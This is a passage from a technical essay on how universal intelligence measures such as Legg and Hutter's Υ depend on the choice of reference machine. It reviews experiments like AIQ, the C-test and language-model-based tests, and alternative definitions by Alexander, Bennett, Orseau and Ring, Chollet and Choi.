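The case for accepting the dependence is that new data revise a prior after someone adopts it. If someone predicts with the machine that flips every bit after the thousandth, and the next bit is another 1, they have made one wrong prediction and their forecast changes. The treatise's main answer to the dependence is that the choice of machine matters less the more a predictor already knows.

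Even for believers, this answer is limited because it applies to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can compute. Sterkenburg reports an argument by the philosopher Sven Neth that the predictor's defenders can't turn to computable approximations to make the theory usable and also rely on converging predictions to make the choice of machine harmless. Two computable approximations need not converge, even on data from a computable source.

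A judge who uses Υ has no comparable way to correct a mistake, because the weights are fixed and no environment turns out to be the real one. If agent 1 beats agent 2 on machine U, that isn't evidence for U's weights, because the same values put agent 2 ahead when weighted by V. Müller's requirement to fix the machine in advance would stop a judge from picking one to suit a favourite agent, but it wouldn't show that the machine was a good choice.

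The judge could treat the weights as beliefs about the world in which the agents will act, and update them on what people have observed. The score would then measure how well an agent is likely to do in our world, which may be more useful than Υ. But people can only observe the results of actions that someone has taken, so a dogmatic prior would continue to influence the scores, just as it continues to influence AIXI. The judge would also have to decide whose observations to count, since a crow's surroundings differ from those of a chess program.

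A public convention fixing the reference machine could at least make all judges report the same number, as the metre does for length. But changing the reference machine can affect which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas changing from metres to feet never affects which of two people is taller, because it multiplies every length by the same factor.

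## What tests on actual reference machines show

The choice of reference machine would matter less if the machines people are likely to choose ranked agents similarly. Almost any ranking can be reversed by some machine, but that machine may be one nobody would use. Only experiments can show how much rankings differ between ordinary machines, and few researchers have run any.

### Random programs as environments

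*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* turns Υ into a practical test, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ). Legg and Veness generate each program by picking random symbols until the one that ends a program comes up, so they don't have to calculate K. A given short program comes up more often than a given long one, so the test needs no explicit weights. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs. All programs that compute the same environment add to its weight, whereas Υ counts only the shortest.

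The reference machine extends BF, a language whose eight one-character instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number stored there, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness chose BF because random strings of its symbols make valid programs, and they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a round, never read or never write. The first bit of each program sets the sign of its rewards, as on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

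The tests compared six agents. Random picks actions at random. Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations. Q(0) is a basic form of *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation. Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in this order from worst to best. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the others kept their order.

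Legg and Veness then changed the machine. They gave the tape 2, 10 or 20 different symbols instead of 5, used more cells for the observation, put the observation before the reward, and raised the time limit. They report that the results stayed qualitatively the same. They admit that BF is only "one data point", but since it was the first and only machine they tried, they hope it is not unusual.

All these variants have the same instruction set. Legg and Veness expect a machine like the programming language Lisp to favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one like Prolog to favour environments with logical rules, but they tested neither. The agents were also easy to rank correctly, since three of the six are successive refinements of one method.

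The programs were also short, and almost 40 per cent of the valid ones had ten symbols or fewer. To get more precise scores, Legg and Veness took extra samples of programs with 20 to 40 symbols and corrected the average for this. An interpreter for another language would probably take hundreds of BF symbols, so hardly any program in the sample could have contained one. The invariance theorem, which relies on interpreters, therefore can't explain why the variants agreed.

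### Repeating the test

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with new random programs and reports that the agents kept their original order on the five-symbol machine. In the longest episodes, the best scores of Freq and the three Q-learners were each about 1 point below the originals, and MC-AIXI's was 4.3 points lower. In episodes of 1,000 rounds, MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than it had originally. Legg and Veness had not published the settings they used for MC-AIXI.

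Changing the number of observation cells made little difference to any agent except MC-AIXI. But changing the number of symbols on the tape altered the agents' ranking, contrary to the original report. Every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of symbols grew, and MC-AIXI's score fell most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-symbol machine too closely.

The weights are only part of the cause, because the number of symbols also determines how many actions an agent can choose from. An agent with 20 actions needs longer to try them all than one with 5. The experiment changed the interface and the reference machine together, so the results don't separate their effects.

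An agent's own settings can matter at least as much as its design. Vadinský ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings on the five-symbol machine. In the longest episodes, the worst group of settings averaged 26.8 points and the best 51.9, a larger gap than those between the best versions of different agents. An agent's AIQ ranking therefore depends partly on how well the agent was tuned. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, considers the test reliable overall but concludes that it depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to changes in its settings.

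In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two more agents, the deep reinforcement learning methods VPG and PPO. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to Q-learning's, but after short training the differences were large. The experiment again used the five-symbol BF machine, so it doesn't show whether other machines would give similar results. Legg and Veness had suggested testing this by adding input and output instructions to the machine behind an older test, the C-test.

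### Questions with one simple answer

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the *C-test* in 1998 (the C stands for comprehension). Each question is a series of letters to continue. A program for a small machine with three registers generates the series, and its difficulty depends on the shortest program that produces it. The measure, devised by Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

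Kt(x) = min (length of p + log₂ of the steps p takes),

where the minimum is over all programs p that produce x. Unlike K, Kt is computable, but finding it can take enormous effort. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test needed more than two trillion program runs to establish the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

A series enters the test only if it is *unquestionable*, meaning that no program of about the same length produces the same letters and then continues differently. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, c, a as an acceptable series, because every short program that starts with those letters continues with b. The test leaves out a, b, b, c, c because two rules of about equal length fit it. One repeats the nth letter n times, which gives c next, and the other writes a once and each later letter twice, which gives d.

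This requirement protects the correct answer against a change of machine. Suppose the simplest program for a series has k bits, and every program that continues it differently has at least k + g. If the new machine lengthens programs by at most c bits and shortens them by at most c′, the simplest program still has at most k + c bits, and its rivals have at least k + g − c′. (Running time is left out here.) The same answer therefore remains the simplest whenever

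g > c + c′.

In the earlier example with ten zeros, g was only 6 and c + c′ was 12, so the new machine could reverse the prediction.

The gap can't be very large for a short series, because there is always a rival that consists of the visible letters followed by a wrong one. Writing out a letter takes about 4.7 bits, so a series would need more than 60 letters to guarantee that its answer stays the same under a total change of 300 bits. Even if the answer stays the same, a change of machine can make one series harder and another easier, which alters how much credit an agent gets for solving each.

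Legg and Veness object that the C-test is not a complete test of intelligence because the letters don't react to what the agent does, so the agent never has to explore. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive alternative, the *anytime intelligence test*. They meant it to work for any agent, whether animal, robot or extraterrestrial, and to give a score whenever the tester stops, with longer tests giving better estimates.

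Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo applied the idea to Q-learning in 2011. They describe their approach as generating environments under a universal distribution instead of using a fixed set of tasks such as mazes. Legg and Veness point out that the environments in the trials did not come from a universal machine. Each environment had 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. The researchers measured the environments' complexity with the file-compression program gzip, which in effect took the place of a reference machine. Gzip is good at finding repeated text but misses many other regularities that a short program could exploit.

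People did no better than simple Q-learning in these trials. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If they are right, the result reflects the choice of environments more than how people compare with Q-learning in general.

### Counting what small machines produce

We can also compare the weights that different machines give to simple objects. If we run many programs and count their outputs, the strings that appear most often should be the simplest. The *coding theorem* makes this precise for a universal prefix machine, where the complexity of a string is within a constant of −log₂ of its probability.

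Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, compared the 4,096 Turing machines that have two states and two symbols with the 256 elementary cellular automata. These automata are rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Among strings of three bits, the Turing machines produced 000 in 43.6 per cent of cases and 001 in only 0.3 per cent. The coding theorem's formula gives 000 a complexity of about 1 bit and 001 a complexity of about 8.

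Delahaye and Zenil started each system once on a background of zeros and once on a background of ones, so that neither symbol had an advantage. They grouped strings that turn into each other when reversed or when 0 and 1 are swapped, because they expected such strings to be equally complex. They ranked the groups by frequency in each collection and compared the two rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They report results for every length from 2 to 12, and the table shows five of these lengths. The two symmetries determine the number of possible groups at each length.

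| String length | Possible groups | Groups compared | Spearman coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 72 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 272 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1,056 | 11 | 0.80 |

The agreement is better than chance, but the comparison covers few of the longer strings, only about one group in a hundred at length 12, presumably because the small systems rarely or never produced the others. The coefficient was lowest at length 6, where most groups were present and there were enough of them to allow disagreement. The frequencies themselves correlated above 0.91 at every length from 4 to 12, but a few very common strings can dominate that figure.

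Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that the two collections approach a single distribution as they include larger systems, and propose calling a machine natural if it preserves that distribution's order. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) extended the counts to the roughly 26.6 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols. In *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues found that strings with a high estimated complexity came from machines that used more instructions. This supports counting as a way to estimate complexity on Turing machines, but it doesn't show that a different kind of machine would give similar estimates.

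Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, used a different kind of reference machine, based on a language called IMP2. It has variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops, much like an ordinary programming language, and they proved that the invariance theorem holds for it. They ran all 2.2 trillion programs of up to 40 bits on a desktop computer in about two days, and the programs produced only 145 different strings.

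Over all strings of up to six bits, the ranking by frequency in IMP2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the rankings from small Turing machines. But among strings of the same length, the correlation was zero for every length from 3 to 6. The overall correlation therefore came almost entirely from ranking short strings as simpler than long ones. By contrast, two ways of estimating complexity within IMP2, by frequency and by the shortest program found, had a correlation of 0.99.

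The zero correlations arise because IMP2's frequencies largely follow numerical order, while small Turing machines treat 0 and 1 alike. IMP2 stores whole numbers and converts them to strings at the end, so 000 stands for 7 and 111 for 14, and smaller numbers are generally easier to produce. On the Turing machines, 000 and 111 are about equally common. Swapping 0 and 1 reverses the numerical order of strings of the same length, so a ranking that follows this order must have no correlation with any ranking that gives each string the same frequency as its opposite. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how IMP2 writes its results, which its designers could easily have chosen differently.

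Leyva-Acosta and colleagues say that IMP2 may need much longer programs before its frequencies approach those of the Turing machines, or that it may be less natural. The second explanation risks being circular, because if disagreeing with small Turing machines makes a machine unnatural, then natural machines will agree by definition. The experiments also compare machines on strings rather than environments, so even perfect agreement would not show that two machines rank agents alike.

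### Tests of language models

Tests based on algorithmic probability have recently been applied to language models, and each assumes its own reference machine. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) asks models to compress audio, text and DNA by writing programs that reproduce them. The programming language they use is the reference machine. The test also includes synthetic sequences generated with a purpose-built language. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, both much weaker than today's models, did very poorly.

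SuperARC, which Alberto Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, uses mostly binary sequences and estimates their complexity with a method that builds on the counts from small Turing machines. Hernández-Orallo summarises its main finding as being that models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly give the equivalent of "print the sequence". He objects that the test doesn't require its sequences to be unquestionable, so rival continuations may be just as good.

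Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, compare language models with an exact calculation. Their machine, F, is related to BF and has five instructions. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter ones more weight. After each example, they could then calculate exactly what someone using those weights should predict. Because F starts with a tape of zeros, the first bit had only a 27.8 per cent chance of being 1, so they added a mirror-image version of the machine to remove this bias.

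Models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions correctly. But Ozelim and Zenil could see a model's probabilities in 46 cases, and in 45 of them these were farther from F's than those of a predictor that always treats 0, 1 and "end" as equally likely. Nobody had told the models about F, and Ozelim and Zenil warn against reading the gap as irrationality, since a model may learn well from the examples but start from a different prior.

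Ozelim and Zenil therefore also measured the models' total log loss, which does not depend on F. For any predictor that updates by Bayes' rule, including Solomonoff's, the prior weight it gives the truth limits this loss. The models' loss was already above 10 bits on 86.7 per cent of 23,998 sequences. If the models were consistently using some other prior, that prior must have given the truth a weight below 1/1,024 in those cases. But these sequences end by the ninth position, and Ozelim and Zenil concede that such short sequences can't rule out an arbitrarily large constant. A model might therefore be using a very different reference machine.

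### Language models as reference machines

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo revived the C-test with language models as the reference machines. A program is now a description in ordinary words, and the lower the probability the model assigns to that description after seeing the series, the more bits it counts as. The difficulty of a series is the lowest bit count of any description found that lets the model continue it correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes in doing so. For H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, the hint "chemical elements" may be enough, whereas a machine like BF would need a program that spells out the list.

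This deliberately makes human culture part of the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test favours English and Western culture, and suggests changing the models to suit other languages. The hint about chemical elements would also not help a non-human animal such as a crow.

Three fairly small models served as reference machines: Qwen3-14B, the smaller Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning from a different developer. Of 107 valid series, they accepted 71, 76 and 80 respectively as unquestionable, and could continue 51, 32 and 38 of those with the help of some description. Twelve other models took the test. A model's ability is the difficulty, in bits, at which its fitted success rate falls to one half. The table gives approximate abilities for five of these twelve, using the midpoint between the difficulties at which they solve two-thirds and one-third of the series.

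| Model tested | On Qwen3-14B | On Qwen3-8B | On Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 144 | 205 | 142 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 27 | 8 |

The rankings of all twelve models have Spearman correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across the three machines. Abilities on Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those on Qwen3-14B, which is mostly a change of unit. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks above Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Qwen3-14B and below it on the other two machines. With so few series, chance may explain this difference. The highest abilities on Qwen3-8B are extrapolations because its hardest series has a difficulty of only 190 bits.

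The difficulty of individual series varies much more between machines than the models' rankings do. One series has a difficulty of 12 bits on Qwen3-14B, which continued it without any description, and 103 on Phi-4-reasoning, which needed a hint. Another has a difficulty of 97 bits on Qwen3-14B and 12 on Phi-4-reasoning. Under the weights of Υ, a difference of 91 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about 2.5 × 10^27. The rankings stay similar here because each series that counts has the same weight, and the machine affects only which series count and their position on the difficulty scale. High agreement on this test therefore doesn't imply that the models would keep their order if the weights were 2^−K.

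A reference machine also has an advantage on its own test, since the test includes only series that it managed to continue. Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 series that both had managed to continue, and they solved 21 and 15. Each model's successes followed its own measure of difficulty more closely than the other model's, clearly for Qwen3-14B and slightly for Phi-4-reasoning. The successes of the twelve other models followed both measures about equally closely. Hernández-Orallo therefore excludes the reference machines from the ranking.

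This is the best evidence so far that different reference machines can rank agents similarly, but the machines were not very different. All three are language models trained on human text, and Hernández-Orallo chose them partly because they fit on a small graphics card. The AIQ experiments used random environments and agents that act, but they used only BF's instruction set. A stronger test would run the same agents on environments drawn from two unrelated languages, such as BF and IMP2, without changing the number of actions.

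## Definitions that try to do without a reference machine

Even if ordinary reference machines ranked agents similarly, someone would still have to choose one. Some researchers have therefore looked for definitions that don't weight environments by program length. We can test each definition by asking what a judge must still choose before using it to compare a person, a crow and a chess program.

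### Letting environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander treats environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. Winning by 10,000 counts no more than winning by 0.00001. Alexander ignores the margin because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are multiplied by 10,000.

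Majority voting can produce cycles. Suppose one environment ranks three agents in the order A, B, C, a second in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Then A ranks above B in two of the three environments, B above C in two, and C above A in two. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that with finitely many voters, any rule that avoids such cycles and meets two mild conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here the dictator would be a single environment. Alexander rejects that because, for any deterministic agent, another agent can earn the same reward in that environment by performing the same actions as a fixed sequence, ignoring its observations.

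With infinitely many voters, a rule without a dictator exists. An *ultrafilter* specifies which sets of environments count as a majority, subject to four conditions:

- The empty set is not a majority.
- A majority remains one if more environments join it.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a majority.
- The environments that two majorities have in common are also a majority.

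The last condition prevents circular rankings. If A earns more than B in one majority of environments, and B earns more than C in another, then A earns more than C in the environments that belong to both, which are also a majority. An ultrafilter is *free* if no single environment is a majority. Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments where A earns more are a majority. Alexander proves that this rule, which does not use Kolmogorov complexity, puts all deterministic agents in a consistent order.

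The judge has to fix a list of environments and an ultrafilter, and Alexander accepts that different choices can produce different rankings. Suppose one agent stops playing once its total reward reaches 1, while another plays the same way but continues. If environments can also give negative rewards, which agent is better depends on how much risk we tolerate. Alexander regards the ultrafilter as a "master-parameter" that absorbs such hidden choices, and thinks a definition should leave unavoidable choices open instead of building them in.

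The comparison depends on the choice of free ultrafilter as completely as it did on the reference machine. If two deterministic agents have different values in some computable environment, each has an environment in which it beats the other. Repeatedly halving that environment's rewards produces infinitely many more. Any infinite set of environments is a majority under some free ultrafilter, so either agent can come out ahead. Free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one, so a judge can't say which one they are using. Alexander sees this as a partial vindication of scholars who think intelligence can't be defined.

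A free ultrafilter also has a consequence that is harder to accept. It never counts a finite set as a majority, so if each environment appears once in the list, results in any finite number of them cannot affect the ranking. Only finitely many environments have programs shorter than a million bits on a given machine, so an agent could do worse than its rival in all of them and still rank higher. Alexander thinks Υ depends too heavily on a few simple environments, but this vote gives them no influence.

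### Scores that differ by less than any fraction

Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, use ultrafilters to refine Υ instead of replacing it. They start with a machine that treats rewards and punishments alike, on which any agent that ignores its rewards scores zero. They then change the machine so that one environment has a one-bit program and its mirror image a two-bit program, while every other environment still has the same complexity as its mirror image. For an agent that ignores rewards, all the other environments cancel out, and the score is exactly

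(1/2 − 1/4) · V = V/4,

where V is the agent's value in the chosen environment. If that environment pays 1 at the start and nothing afterwards, every such agent scores 1/4.

They next choose an environment called a Garden of Eden. It gives the agent a reward of 1 at the start and takes it back the first time the agent performs a forbidden action. One agent has a 1 per cent chance of performing that action in each round, and another has a 99 per cent chance. After 100 rounds, the probability that the first agent still has its reward is about 37 per cent, and for the second it is 10^−200. But over infinitely many rounds both will almost certainly lose it, so both score 0. Anyone who needed an agent for a finite but unknown number of rounds would choose the first.

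Alexander and Pedersen argue that the problem arises because the real numbers are too coarse. They keep the whole series of scores after one round, two rounds and so on, rather than only its limit. To compare two series, they use a free ultrafilter to specify which sets of rounds are decisive, and the series that is ahead throughout a decisive set is greater. Series compared in this way form the *hyperreal numbers*, some of which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The more careful agent is ahead after every action, so it gets the higher score under any free ultrafilter.

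They also prove that an agent's hyperreal score differs from its ordinary one by less than any positive real number. Agents whose ordinary scores differ therefore keep their order, so the refinement can only break ties, not undo a reversal caused by a change of machine. The judge still has to choose the machine, and now also the ultrafilter, which matters if the agents keep overtaking each other. The set of environments must also be narrower, because running totals have to stay between −1 and 1. Alexander and Pedersen grant that discounting would also remove the paradox, but Legg and Hutter had deliberately avoided a discount rate. Alexander and Pedersen answer the objection that their machine is contrived by conjecturing that more familiar machines have similar hidden paradoxes.

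### The weakest rule that fits

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2024) attributes AIXI's dependence on the reference machine to treating the agent as software. A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, so its success depends on both the program and the interpreter. Bennett calls this view of agents *computational dualism* and compares it to Descartes's theory that the mind moves the body through the pineal gland.

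Bennett's alternative describes the agent as part of the world. It starts with a set of possible states of the world and treats each fact as the set of states in which it is true. A body's *vocabulary* is a finite list of facts, such as facts about a particular computer. A statement is any collection of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. Its *weakness* is the number of statements that contain it, including itself, so a statement that rules out less is weaker. A task consists of inputs and the correct ways to complete them, and a policy is correct if it permits exactly those completions. Bennett's learner chooses the weakest policy that fits the examples so far.

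The case for choosing weak policies over simple ones is that a policy's success in new situations depends on what it does, while simplicity only describes how it is written. Bennett (2025) argues in *How to Build Conscious Machines* that all policies can be written in equally simple forms, and reports experiments in which the weakest policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the simplest.

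The vocabulary determines which statements can be counted when measuring weakness, even though weakness doesn't involve program length. In an example based on Goodman's emeralds, suppose a learner has to accept a green stone and reject a blue one, both examined before the date in the definition of "grue". "Green" and "grue" both fit, since each covers the first stone and excludes the second. Let "early blue" mean blue and examined before that date, and let "late green" and "late blue" mean green and blue, respectively, and not examined before it.

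| Vocabulary | Weakness of "green" | Weakness of "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| green, grue, early blue | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus late green | 3 | 2 |
| The same, plus late blue | 2 | 3 |

In the first vocabulary, "green" occurs in two statements, once alone and once with "grue". Adding "late green" creates a third, and the learner then expects later emeralds to be green. Adding "late blue" instead makes it expect blue. If the vocabulary contains all 16 facts definable on the four kinds of stone, the weakest policy is "not early blue", with a weakness of 362 against 248 for each of the other two. This policy permits later stones of either colour, so it doesn't predict which colour they will be. Any preference for "green" comes from the words left out of the vocabulary, as it does from the reference machine in Solomonoff's theory.

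Bennett could reply that a body's vocabulary is a physical fact and not a tester's choice. This is reasonable as an account of how one crow learns, but comparing the crow with a chess program requires a common scale. Bennett defines the *utility* of intelligence in a task as the difference in weakness between the weakest and the strongest correct policies. Adding a word that is true in every state doubles this figure, even though the word carries no information. Bennett acknowledges that a larger vocabulary can raise utility without changing which policies are weakest.

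The theory also needs weights for tasks. Bennett makes all tasks in a vocabulary equally likely, arguing that any other weighting would imply that the environment favors some goals, and cites an earlier proof that weakness is then the best criterion. The paper's own definitions don't support that conclusion. For any set of inputs, a given policy is correct for only one set of correct outputs. Weaker policies are therefore not correct for more tasks than stronger ones, so equal weights give them no advantage, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Weaker policies would have an advantage if a policy counted as correct whenever it permitted every correct output, even if it also permitted wrong ones.

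### An agent that its environment computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring also put the agent inside the world, but they keep a prior over environments. They object that Υ and AIXI treat the agent as immortal and place no limit on its computation. Stuart Russell's earlier theory of *bounded optimality* had limited the agent to a particular computer and a fixed time per step, such as a hundredth of a second. But that computer was outside the environment, so the environment could not damage it.

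In Orseau and Ring's version, the environment itself runs the agent and can alter or destroy it. The agent is a string of bits π₁ at the start, and the environment turns it into π₂, π₃ and so on. Its value after a given history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)],

where the sum covers every possible next state πₜ. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each of these states, u scores the history so far, and γₜ sets how much round t counts. The formula has no separate actions, because the only choice anyone makes is the initial string, which may have at most l bits. It also needs no time limit, since an agent that thinks too slowly simply misses its chances.

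Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and u is 1 as long as the agent's "heart", a pattern inside that square, survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good agent has to detect and avoid them.

Suppose one square can withstand gliders from the left and another can withstand gliders from the right. Which square scores higher depends on whether ρ makes gliders more likely to come from the left or the right. Orseau and Ring suggest that ρ could be a universal prior adjusted for everything we know, which would bring back the reference machine, or an accurate model of the real world, which nobody has. They admit that "we greatly lack insight" into ρ. The choice of u matters just as much, because a stone in a quiet place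 may score higher than a crow if u counts only survival.

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* objects that this framework is too general unless something constrains ρ. It proposes starting from Solomonoff's prior and updating it as if a tentative model of physics had held for some period. It argues that the more detailed the model is, the less the reference machine matters. This is plausible for predicting more of what has already happened, but comparing agents depends on what would happen if someone started each of them. A dogmatic prior about those outcomes can survive any number of observations that don't test it. The article still recommends a simple reference machine, and prefers lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, to a Turing machine.

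### Learning efficiency within a stated scope

François Chollet accepts from the start that a measure of intelligence needs a context. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills within a given scope of tasks. Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

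Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all intelligence, and compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can climb, swim and play basketball, but is not adapted to the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People can find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest possible rules when asked for the longest. Chollet therefore argues that tests should use tasks relevant to people, and calls the value of one scope of tasks over another "entirely subjective".

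In the formula, each task contributes

task value × skill × GD / (P + E),

averaged over the possible courses of training, and the measure averages these contributions over the scope. All three remaining terms are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution to the task. P, for priors, is the fraction already present in the system before training. E, for experience, is the fraction that training supplied as new information. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction still missing for someone who has the untrained system and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. A system scores highly if it had to go far beyond its training and needed little information to do so.

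The paper defines all these fractions as ratios of program lengths on a fixed universal Turing machine, and treats the choice of machine as harmless because complexities agree up to a constant. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, replies that adding a constant to both lengths can greatly change their ratio. If 1 bit of a 100-bit program is missing, the generalisation difficulty is 1/100, or 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the difficulty is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1.

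The same kind of change can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits still missing (for GD) | 60 | 90 |
| Bits from priors and experience | 40 | 50 |
| GD / (P + E) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| The same ratio if every program is 100 bits longer | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The extra length adds 100 bits to the first row but leaves the second unchanged, because priors and experience are differences between two program lengths, so the extra bits cancel out. System 1 therefore moves ahead. The same change would not affect how Υ ranks the systems, since making every program 100 bits longer divides all the weights by the same number. In this respect, Chollet's formula is more sensitive to the machine than Υ, the measure it was meant to improve on.

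Gurevich grants that one could choose a language with little built-in information, but points out that no program can compute or even approximate these complexities. Gurevich thinks the formalism isn't important to Chollet's approach, and the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of that approach largely do without it. The series began in 2019 with puzzles about coloured grids. Its designers try to limit priors instead of measuring them, allowing only *core knowledge*, the basic assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space that people are born with or acquire very early.

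ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs on first contact with a game, compared with people who were also new to it. *Schema* (2026) describes the score, which gives later levels more weight and applies a quadratic penalty for using more actions than people. The score does not count thinking between moves, although Chollet's original paper had mentioned computation, time and energy as other things one might want to save. A system that computes for an hour before each move can therefore match a person who plays immediately.

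Program length again has a minor role, in checking that two games are different enough. The designers test whether one program can solve both games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. The language they write these programs in affects only which games enter the test, not how much each game counts.

Controlling priors is harder in practice than in theory. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an earlier ARC puzzle, used the test's code for turning numbers into colours, which was not in its prompt. The model had evidently learned a good deal about such puzzles beforehand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that tests of this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet could answer that every test has a scope, but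 these games cover a much narrower range of tasks than people can learn.

### Independent outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that involves no rewards or environments. The *intelligence density* of a system is

log N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs, and C is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the shortest program for the other.

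The aim is to distinguish knowing from memorising. A table of all products of two one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, which gives a density of about 0.01. A general method for multiplication might take 800 bits. Its density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.83 for 100 digits and keeps rising as n grows. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. A lookup table fails this test because it must grow with the domain.

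The criterion for knowing hardly depends on how we measure C, since adding or removing a fixed number of bits can't stop the density from growing. But it doesn't rank the systems that pass. Choi's list of them includes a method for addition, a chess engine, a language model and the human brain. To rank them, we have to compare their densities at a particular domain size, and those densities depend on the description.

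Choi says that C depends on the chosen level of description. Storing a neural network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its density, and describing a brain by its molecules instead of its synapses changes the density far more. Choi compares this to the way chemists work with atoms and nuclear physicists with protons. Densities can be compared if everyone uses the same level, but a crow's synapses and a chess program's code have no obvious level in common.

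Choi's definition also still depends on a reference machine. For a Turing machine, Choi equates C with the contents of the tape before the machine starts. A computer with multiplication built in needs only a short instruction on its tape, while another needs 800 bits. Choi also wants C to cover everything that contributes to the output, which might include the computer itself. That would require choosing a language for describing computers.

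Simple programs, such as one that repeats its input, cause more trouble. Most long inputs are independent of one another, so this program's outputs are too. If the program takes 20 bits, its density is 40 times that of the multiplication method for inputs of the same size, and by Choi's criterion it counts as knowing its domain. Choi treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the domain, so a judge could object that repeating numbers is not multiplying them. But then the judge has to say which tasks count before the density means anything.

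### The remaining choices side by side

The table lists what a judge has to fix under each definition.

| Definition | What the judge has to fix | Role of program length |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of environments | List of environments, ultrafilter | None |
| Hyperreal version of Υ | Reference machine, set of environments, ultrafilter | Weights environments |
| Weakest sufficient policy | States of the world, vocabulary, equal weights for tasks | None |
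| Space-time embedded intelligence | Distribution ρ, goal u, weights of rounds, maximum initial length | Limits the initial agent, and shapes ρ if ρ is a universal prior |
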